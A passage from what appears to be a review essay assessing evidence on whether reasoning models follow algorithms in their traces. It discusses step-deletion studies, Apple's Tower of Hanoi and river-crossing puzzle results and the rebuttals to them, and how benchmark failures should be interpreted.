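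These figures probably overstate how many steps are useless, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being tested. Suppose a model is adding two 20-digit numbers and has to give its final answer after working through only the third column. It will probably fail whether the third carry is right or wrong, so that step scores close to zero, even though every later column depends on it. Later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation.

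Zhao, Sun and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps after the model had written the whole trace, and its accuracy barely fell. But the remaining steps may already contain results from the deleted ones. In the trace for 478 + 356, one could delete "8 + 6 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1" and keep "7 + 5 + 1 is 13", which already includes the carry. The model may have needed the first step to write the second, even though the first is unnecessary for reading the finished trace.

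Their training experiment avoids this problem. After training on 300 of its own shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote shorter traces by itself. Its average trace length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, with no loss of accuracy. This is a cut of one third. The abstract gives the cut as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remains. So a substantial part of the original text was unnecessary, but less than the step scores suggest.

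Some of the unnecessary text comes after the model has settled on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. This probability often jumped to a high, stable level in a single step, well before the trace ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A model that runs an algorithm to the end and then keeps writing could produce this pattern.

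Other evidence shows that traces do influence answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured a step's importance by letting the model continue from that point many times and recording how often it succeeded, which gave later steps a chance to use the result. Typical traces contained at least one step that changed the chance of success by ten percentage points or more and had a lasting effect. Wrong answers were determined from the start in only 1% to 3% of responses from ordinary models and 12.4% from a reasoning model. The steps that looked important were often not the ones that affected the chance of success.

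The step-deletion results are therefore evidence against treating each line of a trace as one step of an algorithm, though they don't rule out an algorithm that uses some of the lines. They apply only to the models and problems tested, and a model may need much more of its trace on problems it finds hard. GPT-4 gave correct answers after faulty traces on shift ciphers, and some models found a shortcut before they learned to follow their steps. These findings suggest that how much a given model depends on its trace can vary with the problem and the stage of training.

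### What these methods can miss

Researchers find simple rules more easily than methods spread over many neurons, and this bias affects the arithmetic study as much as the work on Othello-GPT. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rule types themselves, so their search could find only the kinds of rule they had thought of.

A network's method can look more complicated than it is when researchers analyse it in the wrong terms, as happened with modular multiplication. Earlier studies used the waves that explain modular addition to analyse networks that had learned modular multiplication. The networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these were the wrong waves. When the modulus is a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying the numbers means adding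 their exponents. With modulus 7 and base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used a few frequencies and added the exponents by rotation.

Studying a single run of the network can also miss an algorithm that takes many runs. When a model does column addition in a trace, each run only has to produce something like "7 + 5 + 1 is 13". Someone examining the neurons during that run might find a lookup table or a few overlapping rules about digits, and conclude that the model uses heuristics. But column addition is an algorithm because the model fetches the right digits and the latest carry at each step, and that loop spans many runs.

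Researchers could also make the reverse mistake and credit a model with a general algorithm it hasn't learned. An iteration head shows that a model can fetch the right inputs, but its update rule might work only for states that were common in training. To test the whole loop, researchers could change a carry in the middle of a long trace and follow the effect through every later column, while also changing words that should make no difference. If the model runs column addition, the new carry should alter exactly the digits it would alter in correct column addition, wherever it occurs in the trace and even in traces longer than those in training.

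## Tests on large reasoning models

Interventions require access to a model's weights or its full trace, and the developers of the most capable models now keep both private. OpenAI has published no raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Most evidence about these models therefore comes from giving them larger or altered versions of a problem and checking their output.

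### Earlier results

Before reasoning models existed, *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether worked examples in a prompt could teach a model a procedure. The task was to build a single stack, in a given order, from blocks on a table. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20 blocks. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 problems with no examples and 59.3% when the prompt demonstrated exactly this kind of stacking. With every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew, although the procedure is the same for stacks of any height.

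Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and that examples help only when they closely resemble the problem. But GPT-4 still solved 51.3% of problems when the prompt taught a method for all block puzzles (taking every stack apart and then building the new ones), which fits this conclusion poorly. The drop in accuracy as stacks get taller is better evidence, though longer plans also give more chances for mistakes. The study also used prompting rather than training.

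In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the names and numbers in the school-level word problems of GSM8K, and accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. It fell by up to 65 points when they added information that seemed relevant but was not, and by 17 points for the early reasoning model o1-preview. A procedure for the arithmetic does not depend on names, so the first drop suggests that models had partly memorised familiar questions. The second drop is harder to interpret, because a model can calculate perfectly and still misjudge which numbers belong in the calculation. McCoy and colleagues also found that o1-preview was less accurate on shift ciphers when the answer was unlikely text.

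### Apple's four puzzles

The main dispute began with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
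- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move without running code, and a program checked the moves. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. For Tower of Hanoi this happened at about eight discs, which take 255 moves. For Checkers Jumping it happened at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and for River Crossing at three pairs (11 moves). Long traces helped on medium-sized puzzles, but the collapse still came, at a larger size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

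Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution methods for Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry them out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. They take this as a sign that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding a solution.

The Tower of Hanoi collapse is less sudden than it looks on a graph. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves and, if accuracy per move stays constant, roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve 81% with one more disc, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. An error rate of about 0.7% per move would give 18% at eight and 3% at nine. If a model already knows the method and fails through occasional errors like these, giving it the method again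 will not help.

Shojaee and colleagues argue that slips are not the main cause of the collapse. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token instead of sampling, it collapsed at eight discs, slightly earlier than with sampling. But sampling is only one source of error. In Raju and Netrapalli's threshold model, wrong tokens come from small errors inside the network, which remain however the language model picks a token.

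The other puzzles are harder to explain this way. An error rate of 0.7% per move would make only about 7% of 11-move solutions and 15% of 24-move solutions fail. Either single moves in those puzzles are much harder, or the models had no working method. Claude's mistakes on Tower of Hanoi were also uneven. With ten discs, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models failed on River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web. If so, familiarity mattered more than the number of steps, as it partly did for GPT-4 on shift ciphers.

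### Output limits and impossible instances

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied in the same month that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for up to roughly twelve discs, and Apple had tested larger puzzles. Models also cut their answers short deliberately, with one writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple had counted models as failing on impossible puzzles.

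The second objection was right, and the revised version of Apple's paper leaves out those instances, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve discs. The main results don't depend on them. Listing the moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs can be solved with a two-person boat. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that with eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. If the model had failed only because it was cutting its output short, it would have stopped without making a wrong move.

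In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four discs on, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

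On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model did well with up to 100 pairs but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy at any size. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates an actor from their agent. No such routine exists with a boat for three, so the solver has to search for one of a few sequences that work.

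This is fairly good evidence that the model could find a simple rule and repeat it nearly 200 times. It is also evidence against the idea that River Crossing failures come only from a shortage of examples, since puzzles with 100 pairs are very unlikely to be common on the web.

### Where later models fail

Newer models get further on the same puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The average pass rate across models and puzzles still fell steeply between the third and fourth levels. A model's strength on one puzzle didn't carry over to others. GPT-5 Pro passed higher levels of Checkers Jumping than any other model but failed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi,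 which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed.

Utsho and colleagues propose that accuracy should decline gradually as puzzles grow if a model uses an algorithm, and abruptly if it uses heuristics. They observe abrupt declines and conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics. Their formula for Tower of Hanoi undermines this test because it gives the success rate for n disks as per-step accuracy to the power 2ⁿ − 1, which drops abruptly even if the model follows the right procedure throughout. They also kept the token allowance fixed as puzzles grew and counted unfinished answers as collapses, so Lawsen's first objection may apply to the highest levels.

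Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested single moves instead. They gave o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort, the full strategy for Checkers Jumping. They then asked for one move at a time, showing only the current board, much as an inductive scratchpad does. With eleven checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 14% of the 143-move puzzles. Choosing each move by a vote among repeated answers raised this to 76%, but with twelve checkers of each colour, the success rate with voting fell to 16%.

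Voting removes random slips, because different attempts go wrong in different ways, but it can't remove an error that a model makes most of the time. Pushkin and Abbé found that most steps had almost no errors, while on a few steps o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Those steps differed from model to model.

On Checkers Jumping, o4-mini usually chose the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly, typically dropping a red checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. These errors fit Kraus and colleagues' theory, which predicts that transformers will have trouble extending the copying of repeated symbols to longer inputs. Numbering the checkers would give each one a unique marker, a remedy that Pushkin and Abbé suggest but leave for later work. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disc already has its own number, no step had an error rate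 above 8% for o4-mini with up to twelve discs, and most of the errors were wrong choices of move.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a clean algorithm. With fifteen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The board contains all the information needed to choose the next move, so a procedure that used only the board would do equally well in all three cases.

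The paper's method, LEAD, exploits this. When attempts at a step disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and LEAD settles the step by a vote among those predictions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with thirteen checkers, and GPT-5.2 solved all of its puzzles with up to sixteen checkers, the largest of which take 288 moves. These models could therefore carry out a given strategy far beyond 24 moves, where the models in Apple's study collapsed, but they needed a program to manage the steps.

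### The claim about GPT-5.5

In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but he did not describe the quirk in the interview. It may have been a learned habit of giving up on long answers, which would fit the shorter traces near the collapse but not the illegal moves early on.

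Checking the claim would require rerunning Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, without code, at sizes well beyond those where earlier models failed. *MechReasoner* (2026), which tests reasoning about simple physical mechanisms, offers indirect evidence. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of nine models when they answered directly, but in all six families of tasks its accuracy was between 19.6 and 75 points lower on the most complex problems than on the simplest. This decline may not carry over to Apple's puzzles, because complex physics problems may be harder at every step, whereas a larger Tower of Hanoi only has more steps.

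Other tests show that newer models decline later or more slowly. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40% on the longest problems in one set of proof tasks, while Gemini 3.1 stayed almost perfect. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning training on problems that require following long chains. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate without reasoning rose above 85% at the hardest point, while the error rates of reasoning models stayed below 3.5%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate, though small, grew with the length of the chain, as it would if slips compounded.

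### Executing a procedure and writing a program for it

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models whose accuracy had collapsed at about eight discs when they wrote out the moves.

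A correct program is short and works for every number of discs, so these models can produce the algorithm, but that doesn't show that they worked it out. Shojaee and colleagues note that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise in recursion. They compare letting a model use tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands.

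Whether the comparison is fair depends on the question being asked. A model that writes and runs the right program has solved the problem for practical purposes. But the program is limited evidence about the model's own method, because the computer carries out the moves, and the model's traces could still come from heuristics that only roughly follow the procedure it can write down. A program for a puzzle with newly invented rules would be much better evidence than one for a famous puzzle, since the model could not have memorised it.

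Pushkin and Abbé describe another way to divide the work. In a 2025 study by Meyerson and others, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, language models solved a very large Tower of Hanoi. Each call to a model handled one step, and a vote chose among several answers to that step. The models supplied a step reliable enough to repeat a million times, while ordinary software kept the state and ran the loop. The whole system follows an algorithm, but a single model writing one long trace would also have to run the loop, which is where models broke down on Apple's puzzles.

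### Retrieval or reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the block-stacking study, thinks that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval", which he describes in the interview with Quanta Magazine as between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace helps the model recall steps that resemble those in its training, and the model combines them. Training can extend a model's "inference horizon", Kambhampati's term for the length of procedure it can follow, without teaching it the algorithm. He says that Apple's puzzles exposed that horizon.

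This account fits the success of models trained on irrelevant traces and the uneven results across puzzles. It's less clear what would count against it, since it can explain a model's failure at eight discs as reaching its horizon and a later model's success at twelve as the result of training that moved the horizon. The account becomes testable when it predicts where the horizon lies. For example, it could predict that a model will do worse on an unfamiliar puzzle than on a familiar one with equally difficult steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs in River Crossing is some evidence against a version based only on familiarity with whole puzzles, but not against one that allows a model to retrieve and repeat a simple routine.

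Bubeck says that models reason as a human would, and gives the example of the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Bubeck says that anyone can read the chain of thought, but according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released a summary of the trace that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Readers can check the mathematics in such a summary, but not whether the original trace contained wrong steps or whether changing a step would have changed the answer. The summary therefore provides little evidence about how the model reached the proof.

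Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a position between the two. Mitchell agrees that traces improve accuracy, but says that they need not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of the text is unnecessary. In a study by Mitchell's group, reasoning models scored very well on visual puzzles that work like analogies, partly by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine.

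For example, suppose the intended rule of a puzzle is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example is also the one with the most coloured squares in its row. A model that counts coloured squares in rows will give the right answer until it gets a puzzle where a different shape has the most.

### What proofs of open problems show

The strongest argument against retrieval is that AI has now solved famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpöge's 2026 formalisation of a more general version of the hypothesis in the proof checker Lean. It also cites formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

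A model cannot solve an open problem by retrieving a stored answer, because no training data contains one, and a text that only resembles a proof will not pass a proof checker. A bag of heuristics that covered only problems similar to solved ones would not be enough either. A weaker form of Kambhampati's view is still tenable, in which models retrieve familiar steps and combine them in new ways. But if such combinations can solve open problems, "retrieval" no longer implies much of a limit on what models can do.

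Such proofs do not show that a model applies one fixed algorithm reliably at every size. Proving a theorem is a single task with no size to increase, and a model has to succeed only once. A checker also keeps errors from accumulating, because the model can retry any line that fails. To have a 50% chance of writing a million-line proof correctly in one pass, a model could make only about one error per 1.4 million lines. With a checker, a model that gets nine in ten lines right would need only about 1.1 million attempts at individual lines. A checked proof is therefore evidence of good search but very little evidence of per-step accuracy.

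The unit distance result is better evidence on this point because Bubeck says the model worked without Lean. It shows that a model can sometimes keep a long argument sound by itself. We would need to know how many comparable problems the model failed on to estimate how often it can do this.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows that a model may fail most of the time at questions it can sometimes solve. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of 100 mathematics questions 20 times and solved 44 of them at least once. It was right in 294 of its 2,000 attempts, so it succeeded about a third of the time on those 44 questions. Models have since become much more reliable on these questions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 correctly with one attempt at each.

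Leading models still make mistakes on very easy problems. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but on average they answered all four correctly in only 85.8% of families. Kelly and colleagues present this gap as a hidden weakness in reliability, but independent errors would produce most of it, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right 89% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also involved visual perception, so the test is better evidence of how models read pictures than of how they carry out procedures.

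Long practical tasks are a harder test of robustness. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on 77 tasks, including rebuilding existing software, which they complete by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of them, and only GPT-6 Astra did better. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. Models that can run any program they write still fail many of these tasks, so errors in executing moves by hand are not the only obstacle. However, these tasks have no single known procedure, and a failure could just as easily come from a bad plan as from poor execution.
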